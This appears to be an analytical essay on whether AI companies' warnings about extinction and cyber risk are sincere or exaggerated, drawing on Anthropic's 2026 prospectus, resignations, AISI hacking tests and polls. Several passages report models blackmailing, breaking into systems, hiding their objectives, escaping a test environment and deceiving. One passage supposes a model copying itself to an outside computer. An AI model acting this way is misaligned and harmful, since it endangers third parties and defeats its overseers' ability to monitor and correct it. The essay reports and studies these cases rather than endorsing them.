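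So far only Anthropic has faced this test. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October, and Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that the regulator had declared the registration effective and that the shares would cost $83 each. OpenAI filed in June, but CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* describes the filing as confidential, so outsiders cannot compare its risk factors with Altman's speeches.

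In its IPO filing, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors in the filing, compared with 15,600 for Meta and 50,400 for the next longest among a selection of technology companies. Anthropic disclosed that models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail, and that four of its models had got into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. In one case, a model found a password, gained administrator access and read somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no sign of the models pursuing goals beyond the tasks it had given them.

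*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes Anthropic admitting that its models have become better at hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they are aligned "may decline as a result".

Anthropic's IPO filing warns that AI may pose "existential risks to humanity", but the phrase would probably be there whether or not Amodei believed it. A company can easily get into trouble for leaving a risk out of a prospectus, and almost never for including one that doesn't happen. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, had already posted that AI could kill all humans, and about 40 million people had seen the post. No competent lawyer would then have left extinction out. The Straits Times (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, reported the phrase in a draft three weeks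 after his post, and *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* (Barmann, 2026) still quoted it in November.

Nolan reports that Anthropic acknowledged that this concern exists even "within our organization". This is more informative than a vague warning about the future because it makes a factual claim about the people who work there, which could be false.

The prospectus is also milder than what Anthropic's people say elsewhere. Nolan compares it with Amodei's public estimate of 10% to 25%, which she describes as the probability that AI destroys humanity, though the 25% was for things going "really, really badly", which covers more than extinction. Mowshowitz, who thought the filing played down the danger, also complains that it mentions existential risk "in the passive voice", as if nobody were causing it. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends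 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that such a long list of dangers to shareholders includes little about dangers to everyone else.

The law hardly punishes companies for exaggerating risks, so Anthropic could have safely made the warning stronger. That weakens the argument a critic could make that the fear shrinks once exaggeration can be punished. Anthropic more likely softened the language to avoid putting buyers off, which counts against the idea that it sells through fear. The prospectus is weaker evidence about whether Amodei believes what he says. It reflects somewhat poorly on him either way, since someone who thinks there is a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe might be expected to insist on a longer warning.

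### People who left

Anyone can claim a belief, so the best evidence that people hold it is what they give up for it. Three resignations are cited most often, and they differ a lot in how much the person gave up.

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023. Ball writes that he did so to be freer to "talk about the dangers of AI". He was 75 and had little need for a salary, so leaving cost him little money. But he was also saying that his life's work might have been a mistake, which few people do for publicity. And he cannot have been marketing Google's products, because he no longer worked there.

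Daniel Kokotajlo expected to lose more money when he left OpenAI in 2024. The company asked him to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and by refusing he risked losing shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI dropped the demand and he kept the shares. He didn't know that would happen when he refused, so his refusal is as strong a signal as if he had lost them.

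Coxon's case is the best known and the most disputed. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was "acting responsibly". Mills (2026) published an interview with him in *Scoop* the next day, under a headline saying that he had given up his equity.

Anthropic staff have to stay for six months before they own any of their shares, and Coxon gave his up by leaving after four. He was right to tell Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", but he still owns shares in OpenAI. If talk of extinction makes every AI company look more valuable, as the critics think, he could still profit from it. That seems a roundabout way to make money, though, especially as he accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

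Coxon's post and his interview with Mills are also in some tension. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, but told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that it would, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". These statements are compatible if he thinks that racing towards superintelligence is irresponsible in itself. Mills calls him a whistleblower, but that word usually means someone who has exposed specific wrongdoing, and Coxon mostly reported what people in the industry believe.

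Ball describes him as a junior researcher, which is a fair reason to doubt how much he knows about Amodei's real opinions, but not to doubt that he knows his own. Gary Marcus, a well-known AI sceptic, takes a similar position in a passage quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*. Marcus thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI will do soon, but finds his first-hand account of the thinking inside the two companies plausible.

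### People who stayed

The replies from people who still work in the industry may be more revealing than the resignation. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Anthropic's main selling point is that it is the careful company, so these statements would be very bad marketing.

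Zeteo collected similar posts from others. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, said Coxon's fear was common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI found the pace of progress "frankly terrifying", though he didn't want to put a number on the risk of extinction. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and adds that Amodei then published a plan to keep building.

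These people chose to post, so their posts don't show how many of their colleagues quietly disagree. Most of them also risked little by agreeing with a post that their own chief executive mostly endorsed. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo's writers asked whether he and his colleagues would do so when the company sold its shares. The question is slightly unfair because nobody is offering him that trade, but this also means he can make the promise without giving up any shares.

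Josh Marshall, the editor of Talking Points Memo, has a different objection. He thinks insiders who put the chance of extinction at under 10%, over 10% or over 50% have no way of working out such numbers, and he compares the habit to a late-night conversation in a student dormitory. He doesn't accuse them all of bad faith. Their fear may be sincere even if they made up the figures and "greater than 10%" doesn't mean very much.

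### How much a resignation proves

A resignation can be strong evidence about the person who resigns but weak evidence about the company. A calculation with numbers I made up shows why.

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a certain researcher really fears a catastrophe. If she does, there is a 2% chance that she will resign this year, give up her shares and warn the public. If she doesn't, the chance is only 0.1%, because few people throw away money for a belief they don't hold. Then she resigns. The chance that her fear is real is now

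(0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.001) = 0.95.

Her sacrifice raises your estimate that her fear is real from 50% to 95%. If she had a better-paid job waiting, she would have been much more likely to leave even without any real fear. Raising that probability from 0.1% to 1% lowers your estimate to 67%.

Now suppose that you want to know whether the company's leaders are cynics who don't believe their own warnings, and that you again start at 50%. The company has 1,000 researchers. If the leaders are sincere, each researcher has a 0.1% chance of resigning in protest this year. If the leaders are cynics, more people become disgusted and the chance doubles to 0.2%. The probability that at least one person resigns is

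1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63% if the leaders are sincere, and

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ = 86% if they are cynics.

A resignation is likely whether or not the leaders are cynics, so it is weak evidence. It raises the chance that they are cynics from 50% to 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.63) = 58%.

Five resignations in one year would be much stronger evidence. The chance of five or more is about 5% if leaders are cynical but only 0.4% if they are sincere, which would make cynicism more than 90% likely. This assumes that each researcher decides independently. But one dramatic resignation may encourage others, as Coxon's post encouraged people to speak, in which case five resignations might be little stronger evidence than one.

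In this example, Coxon's resignation alone makes cynicism slightly more likely. His testimony that senior people are more frightened than they admit is separate evidence against cynicism, and its strength depends on how many of them he actually talked to.

### What the companies have given up

Companies can also show sincerity by accepting losses that an insincere company would avoid. Defenders point out that the leading laboratories pay for safety research and have sometimes delayed new models. This is evidence of sincerity, but it isn't very strong, because the same research makes products more reliable and a delay may have several causes. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 isn't evidence of sincerity, because the government forced it.

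Giving up control is more persuasive. OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose board could dismiss the chief executive, an unusual structure for founders trying to get rich. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days. Anthropic's prospectus describes a trust of people with no financial stake in the company, who can choose most of its directors. However, the seven founders keep 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting them overrule the trust if the employees agree. The trust is some evidence of sincerity, because an insincere company would have had little reason to create it, but the evidence might be stronger if the trust were harder to overrule.

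Many people consider all of this irrelevant. They ask why Amodei is building AI if he thinks it has a 10% to 25% chance of ending in catastrophe, and his critics conclude that he can't really believe it.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because he may think others will build AGI anyway. Suppose he believes the chance of catastrophe is 20% if only his rivals build it, and 18% if Anthropic is among the leaders and makes everyone a little more careful. He would then have a good reason to carry on, the same one OpenAI's founders gave for competing with Google. This belief is suspiciously convenient for someone who becomes very rich by acting on it, and Soares and Yudkowsky were telling people years ago that it was wrong, but people often sincerely believe convenient things.

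A company that slowed down while its rivals carried on would give far better evidence of its sincerity than any essay or prospectus. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has told investors that it will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but that the rest of its proposals for pacing development would have to apply to the whole industry. Its business plan is to use its models to build better models, which Coxon told CNN he was afraid of, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that fails.

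## Testing whether the companies exaggerate

Sincere warnings can still be exaggerated. When a company's prediction has a deadline, anyone can check it for exaggeration by comparing it with what happened.

### How to score a prediction

A fair test starts by collecting predictions before anyone knows how they turned out. Each prediction needs a date and an event specific enough that people who disagree about AI would agree on whether it happened. "AI will transform medicine" is too vague to test. "Regulators will approve a drug designed by AI before 2030" is better, but someone still has to decide how much of the design work the AI must have done. Such criteria should be set in advance, because afterwards both sides will be tempted to choose the interpretation that suits them.

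Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *p* is the probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose an executive gives a 90% chance that AI will win a certain programming contest this year, an 80% chance that half of all hospitals will use it to read scans, and a 70% chance that it will replace a tenth of call-centre workers. Only the first happens. The score is

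((0.9 − 1)² + (0.8 − 0)² + (0.7 − 0)²) / 3 = (0.01 + 0.64 + 0.49) / 3 = 0.38.

A perfect score is 0, and this executive did worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by always saying 50%.

Exaggeration means erring on the high side, but the Brier score doesn't show the direction of errors. The executive's forecasts average 80%, but only 33% of the events happened, so he overstated AI's progress by 47 points. A sceptic who gave the same three events 20%, 10% and 10% would get a better score, 0.22, but understate progress by 20 points.

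Most statements about AI don't come with a probability. An executive who says that something "could" happen has predicted almost nothing, although many listeners will hear a forecast. The best a scorer can do is try several plausible probabilities and see whether the verdict changes.

### Famous hits and famous misses

Judging forecasters only by their memorable predictions can make them look much better or worse than they are. A forecaster who gives each of 100 predictions an 80% chance and gets 80 right is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.16 (lower is better). A critic who counted only the 20 misses would get a score of 0.64, and an admirer who counted only the 80 hits would get 0.04.

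*Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, lists only failed predictions by technology leaders. Bill Gates said in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years, and Elon Musk said about fifteen years ago that a man would walk on Mars within ten years. These are fair examples of bad predictions, but neither is about AI.

It is just as easy to make sceptics look foolish. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that a model trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. OpenAI's chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year, though one wrong prediction is weak evidence about the accuracy of his others.

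### OpenAI's warning about GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of text in fairly convincing English. The company released only a small version because it worried that people might use the full one to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. Amodei was then OpenAI's research director, and critics were already accusing the company of hype.

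OpenAI released larger versions in stages, then the full model that November, when it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The company had found people discussing misuse on public forums. Researchers working with OpenAI had also shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but this did not show that anyone had done so.

The lack of misuse makes OpenAI's warning look exaggerated if the company meant that releasing GPT-2 would probably cause serious harm, but it hardly counts against the warning if the company meant only that harm was possible. OpenAI gave no probability, so a scorer can't tell which it meant.

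Two graduate students published their own copy of the full model in August 2019, before OpenAI's final release, so anyone who wanted such a tool already had one. It would therefore be unfair to dismiss the result by crediting OpenAI's caution with preventing misuse. However, some misuse may have gone unnoticed, because it is hard to tell whether a program wrote a given piece of spam.

### Claude Mythos Preview

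Seven years later, in April 2026, Amodei's company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but restricted access to it because it could find and exploit flaws in software. Selected partners could use it to search important software for flaws, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Sam Altman called this "fear-based marketing".

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the model that month. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. No model could solve any of these before April 2025. AISI also gave it a harder test, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

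These results support Anthropic's claim about the model's ability, but not every conclusion people drew from it. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, a clear but not radical improvement on the 16 completed by the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network also had weak security and nobody defending it, and AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

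Within weeks, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had about the same ability as Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview did better on the same network and also solved a simulation of industrial control systems that the first version had failed to solve.

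AISI then spent five months building a much harder test, called Zero Energy. AISI's earlier test networks contained a weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy had strong security and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the result as a "rapid advance" since April.

| Model | Simulated network | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | Small company, weak security | 3 of 10 |
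| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | Industrial control systems | None |
| GPT-5.5 | Small company, weak security | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Small company, weak security | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Industrial control systems | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of the 11 that finished |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

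Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had turned off the safeguards that stop the public from using the models this way, and a mistake in the setup gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The network had no active defenders, so the test doesn't show that the models could succeed against a company whose security staff were watching.

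### OpenAI's own rating

By then OpenAI was making stronger claims about its own models than the one Altman had objected to. Under its rules for dangerous abilities, a model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model was Critical, and in September it gave Astra that rating. SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's tests Astra found two previously unknown flaws by itself and took full control of a computer with a hardened operating system.

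AISI said its results supported the rating. Other outside evidence is weaker. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the success rate on its hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, but that neither model solved any of the "Elite" ones. So a reasonable critic could accept that Astra is far more capable than earlier models and still doubt that it fully meets OpenAI's definition.

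OpenAI's rating doesn't prove that Altman was wrong in April, because Astra may be more dangerous than Mythos Preview was, and he may have been objecting to Anthropic's tone or motives. But if he meant that Anthropic had invented or greatly exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities, the AISI tests are evidence against his claim.

AISI's own expectations were too low. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes an earlier example. AISI measures the length of the tasks a model can reliably complete, in human working time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the revised trend too. AISI has no shares to sell, and although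 it may have an incentive to make AI look dangerous to justify its budget, its forecasts show no sign of exaggeration.

### What happened to software security

A model's ability to attack networks does not show how much harm will follow. Security researchers give each publicly reported software flaw a number in a catalogue called CVE. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the catalogue gained more than 100,000 entries in 2026 by 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to people searching for flaws with AI. VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit about 1.4% of the flaws, the same share as before.

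The steady share is less reassuring than people sometimes suggest. If it stayed at 1.4% while the total rose from 48,150 to 100,000, then the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled, from about 670 to 1,400.

Another count shows a smaller rise. Martin Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that Cisco's security researchers found a 105% rise in published flaws in a year, but only a 37% rise in additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws. On those figures, the share of flaws that attackers exploit fell by about a third. Microsoft's October release dealt with 1,415 flaws, of which attackers had exploited one.

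Both counts suggest that AI has so far helped people find flaws more than it has helped them attack. In July, Poireault's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026) reported the same view from a VulnCheck researcher. However, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was also measurably changing the pace of exploitation. Predictions of an immediate wave of disasters were wrong, but attacks have probably increased.

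### Whether Project Glasswing lived up to its launch

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it said it had already found "thousands" of serious flaws. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck asks whether this was an "overhyped marketing campaign". By November, VulnCheck could credit Anthropic with only 442 CVE entries, about 0.5% of the year's total, and attackers had exploited only two of them. VulnCheck concludes that the evidence doesn't support the story about danger.

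The two exploited flaws are poor evidence for that conclusion. Anthropic restricted the model so that the people who maintain software could learn about flaws before attackers did. Attackers would exploit very few of the flaws the model found if this plan worked, but also if the flaws had never been dangerous. To test the warning properly, we would need to know what would have happened if Anthropic had given the model to everyone in April.

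VulnCheck's criticism about repairs is stronger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public record listed 7,349 of nearly 38,000 possible flaws at the start of November. Removing duplicates and withdrawn reports left 5,276. Of these, 217 were fixed, 4,866 had been reported to maintainers but not yet fixed, and 193 had not yet been reported.

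KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked these numbers against Anthropic's summary and found that VulnCheck had chosen the less flattering count. Anthropic counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they replied to its report. That is about 12% of the flaws it has reported, compared with about 4% on VulnCheck's count. Neither figure includes the fixes that partners such as Microsoft made in their own software, and outsiders can't see those fixes. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws.

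A low repair rate doesn't show that the flaws are imaginary, because many maintainers are volunteers and can't repair thousands of flaws as fast as a model can report them. Anthropic can't check them that fast either. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. The duplicates, which VulnCheck counts against the project, are mostly evidence that the model found real problems, because somebody else had found them too.

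But there is direct evidence that Anthropic's model overstates how serious the flaws are. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical in severity, while maintainers put 51.3% in those categories. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports. He found that 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor, and he had not yet judged the other nine.

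If the maintainers' 51.3% held for all 5,276 flaws, about 2,700 would be serious, enough to support the claim of "thousands", though the claim might not hold if curl's experience were typical. Most of the maintainers haven't given a verdict, so the claim is plausible but unproven. So far, the launch's promise of protection looks more exaggerated than its claim about the model's dangerous abilities.

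### Predictions about code and jobs

Two of Amodei's 2025 predictions show why it's useful to score abilities separately from consequences. In March he said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. In May he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

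The first deadline for the prediction about code was September 2025. If Amodei meant all the code in the world, he was wrong. Satya Nadella had put the AI-written share of Microsoft's code at 20% to 30% that April, and nothing suggests that the whole industry reached 90% five months later. Amodei later said that the prediction had come true inside Anthropic, but he hadn't originally limited it to Anthropic. If "I think" meant an 80% chance, his Brier score is 0.64, while somebody who gave it a 10% chance scores 0.01 (lower is better).

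He was closer to the truth about the direction, since AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories by late 2026. METR's measurements show how fast the underlying ability grew. In March 2025, the best models had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. In November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

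METR itself had not expected this. In March 2025 it estimated that the length of task was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, 20 months would have taken it from one hour to

2^(20/7) = 7 hours.

The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks, but the gap between 7 and 27 hours is too large for that to fully explain. So a forecaster who expected the existing trend to continue would have underestimated AI's ability, while Amodei overestimated how quickly people would hand over their code to it.

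It is too early to judge the prediction about jobs, because its deadline is May 2030. The early end of his range has passed without the prediction coming true, as American unemployment was still below 5% in early 2026. There are some signs of a smaller effect. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records to study American workers aged 22 to 25, and found that their employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to others since late 2022. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, 2026) estimates that global call centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak.

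Both figures are far short of half of all entry-level jobs, and AI may not be the only cause of either fall, because young workers often suffer first when companies stop hiring for any reason. Amodei said only that such a loss "could" happen, but he will have been badly wrong unless the effect accelerates sharply.

These cases suggest that the companies have been more accurate about what AI can do than about what will follow from it. That makes sense, because a laboratory can measure its own models but has no special knowledge of how quickly hospitals, employers or criminals will use them. But these are a few hand-picked, well-known predictions, and a proper test should not rely on such a sample. Nobody seems to have scored a complete list of the companies' predictions.

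### The sceptics' record

Sceptics' claims should be tested in the same way. The survey they cite most often comes from a 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society for AI researchers. The panel asked 475 people, most of them academics, whether scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI, and 76% thought this unlikely or very unlikely.

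That result is good evidence that many experts doubted the companies' plan in early 2025. Nobody can score it as a forecast, because the question gave no deadline and "unlikely" is not a number. It's also unclear what counts as a current approach. The models of 2026 use far more computing power than those of 2025, but developers have also changed how they train them. If a later model became AGI, sceptics could attribute it to new ideas and the companies to scaling alone.

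The missing deadline also makes the statement hard to refute. A company's prediction of AGI by 2028 can be checked when that date arrives. The claim that scaling won't produce AGI could be disproved at any time but never confirmed, because companies can always say they need a bigger computer.

A bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, handles these problems better. At the end of 2024 they agreed on ten tasks, such as writing a prize-worthy book and making a Nobel-level discovery. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage will give $20,000. The deadline and tasks are clear, and a panel of judges will decide. The odds say less about Marcus than one might expect. Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above

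20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) = 91%,

so Marcus could sensibly take the bet even if he thought AI would probably succeed.

### What scoring cannot settle

The most important warning, that AI could cause human extinction, is also the hardest to score. Evan Hubinger puts the chance of this happening in the next ten years above 10%. If humanity survives those ten years, a forecast of 10% gets a Brier score of 0.01, a forecast of 1% gets 0.0001, and a forecast of 0% gets a perfect 0. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to calculate the scores. The results will therefore always seem to favour whoever gave the lowest number, whatever the real risk was.

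Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a broader objection to such forecasts. They searched two academic databases in September 2024, found 188 publications on AI and existential risk, and kept 81 peer-reviewed papers for close reading after screening. They argue that the futures in these papers can "neither be proven or disproven", so readers can only judge how plausible they are. In their view, probabilities give guesses an "aura" of precision and turn authors into experts who seem able to calculate the future.

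Many of the papers also leave AGI poorly defined and treat AI's progress as automatic. Bareis and colleagues found that almost none discussed what that progress depends on, such as chips, investment and politics. The philosopher David Thorstad was one exception. He argued that explosive growth in AI's abilities was unlikely because hardware was improving more slowly and research was becoming less productive.

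These are good criticisms of the papers, but Bareis and colleagues also conclude that such futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to anything policymakers should prioritize. That doesn't follow from the review. If nobody can disprove these futures, the papers' weak arguments for them don't show that they're unlikely. Bareis and colleagues also acknowledge that the two databases they searched don't contain all of the relevant research. Much technical work on AI safety appears in preprints and on company websites, and the search predates the tests and break-outs of 2026.

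The review also overlooks that giving a probability makes a guess easier to criticise. Someone who writes "10%" may be guessing, but readers can compare the number with other guesses and ask what would change it. This is harder to do when the writer makes the same guess but only calls the danger "serious".

The best reply to Bareis and colleagues is that theories about extinction also imply what will happen first. They complain that the literature is unclear about which warning signs to look for, but its writers could fix that. If capable systems tend to pursue their tasks in ways their developers didn't intend, some should do so before any can threaten humanity. AISI reported in 2026 that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations during one of its cyber tests. It also found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more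 often than earlier OpenAI models did. People worried about loss of control would expect such incidents, though few had predicted them with a published date and probability.

Intermediate predictions can narrow the disagreement without ending it. Suppose one person puts the chance of an eventual catastrophe at 20% and another at 1%. They agree on a warning sign, for example that by the end of 2028 a model will copy itself to an outside computer and run there for a week before anybody notices. They also agree that this has an 80% chance of happening if AI is on course for catastrophe and a 30% chance if it isn't. If it happens, the first person's estimate should rise to

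(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 40%,

and the second person's to about 2.6%. If it doesn't happen, their estimates should fall to about 7% and 0.3%. Both have learned something, but they are still far apart. They would need several such signs to come close to agreement, and they would first have to agree on how likely each sign is in a world where AI turns out to be safe. A worried researcher might call an escape like this almost impossible in such a world, while a sceptic might expect a few of them from any complicated software.

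## Testing whether fear and hype win customers, investors and public trust

The effect claim can be true even if the executives are sincere and accurate. But a speech earns a company money only if people notice it, it convinces them that AI is more powerful than they thought, and that belief makes them buy the company's products, invest in it or trust it. Even then, the company can lose overall. Suppose a chief executive warns that AI is dangerous, and 400 of 1,000 office managers hear about it. The warning convinces 100 of them that AI is more powerful than they thought, and 20 of those buy a subscription. If 30 others get scared and cancel theirs, the company ends up with ten fewer customers.

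Attention is probably the easiest thing to win. Jacob Coxon's resignation got 100 million views. But many people don't hear about even dramatic AI news. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that most focus group participants that summer hadn't heard of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception.

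### What Americans think AI can do

Company leaders have been predicting AGI for years, so if their statements work as the critics think, many people should by now believe that AI will soon outperform humans. Around the start of April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans how AI compared with professionals at 22 kinds of work, and how it would compare in ten years. Each person rated 15 of the 22 kinds of work, chosen at random.

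| Task | AI is better now | AI will be better in ten years | AI will be worse in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% | 20% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% | 23% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% | 34% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% | 33% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% | 41% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% | 44% |

Only five of the 22 tasks had more people expecting AI to be better than professionals in ten years than expecting it to be worse. These expectations fall far short of AGI, so evidently many Americans either haven't heard the companies' forecasts or don't believe them.

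In the same poll, 61% thought AI would affect society a lot, but 46% expected the effects to be negative and only 31% expected them to be positive. Asked to pick words for how they felt about advances in AI, 47% chose "concerned" and 21% chose "impressed". The critics' argument works only if people are impressed, and concern seems to be the more common reaction. But the poll can't show what people would have thought if the executives had kept quiet, which would require an experiment.

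### Experiments with messages

Critics often blame hype on words that make AI sound human. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such words change people's minds. They collected 900 responses online in the United States between January and May 2026 and kept the 815 that passed a reading test. Four groups read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, the programs that choose what to show people on sites such as YouTube. One version of each text used human terms, such as "how they think", and the other gave the same information in mechanical terms. A fifth group, with 97 people in the final sample, read articles about catastrophic dangers, including a passage suggesting that AI might soon "rival the immense power of nuclear weapons".

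Everyone answered questions before and after reading, including whether AI would equal human doctors in 10 to 20 years and whether people might lose control of it. Human-sounding language made no substantial difference. Hou and colleagues based this conclusion on Bayes factors, which compare how likely the results are under two hypotheses. For example, a Bayes factor of 10 in favour of no effect means the results are ten times as likely if the wording made no difference as they are if it did.

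Human-sounding language had no effect, but this can't be because nobody changes their mind in one sitting, since the articles about danger changed people's views substantially. Repeated exposure to such language might still change views. The reading test came after the texts and removed 38 of the 200 people in one language-model group but 25 of the 200 in the other, a small flaw that could have made the groups less comparable.

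Other experiments also found that alarming material makes people more worried about AI. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of the danger. In a pilot experiment that Wilson described on the Effective Altruism Forum, 79% of participants reported more concern about catastrophic risks after spending an average of about three minutes on educational material. That figure is probably too high, because people who have just read a warning can easily guess what answer the researcher wants. In the same pilot, 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation, which a company hoping to gain from fear might not welcome.

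None of these texts was a statement by an AI executive, but Engagious tested an argument that cited executives' warnings. Its focus group participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In July 2026, conservative and liberal groups heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, which people found much more persuasive.

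Perhaps people discount a warning from someone with something to sell but believe an example of actual harm. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script between the rounds, and focus groups are usually too small and unrepresentative to measure an effect. Engagious was looking for a message that would build support for safety rules, so it had no reason to check whether fear made anyone want to buy AI.

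Engagious also tested an optimistic script, and participants didn't believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy. British evidence is similar. *UK Compass*, a report on research by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, describes a dial test of five policy messages alongside a survey with an effective sample of 2,774 adults in December 2025. Concrete messages on subjects such as copyright and protection for workers scored between 71 and 76 out of 100. The best ones named who was responsible, what was at stake and what to do about it. Messages that offered hope without a plan did well while people were listening but much worse when people thought about them afterwards. These were political messages, so the result may not apply to a company's promises, although a promise of "universal prosperity" also seems to offer hope without a plan.

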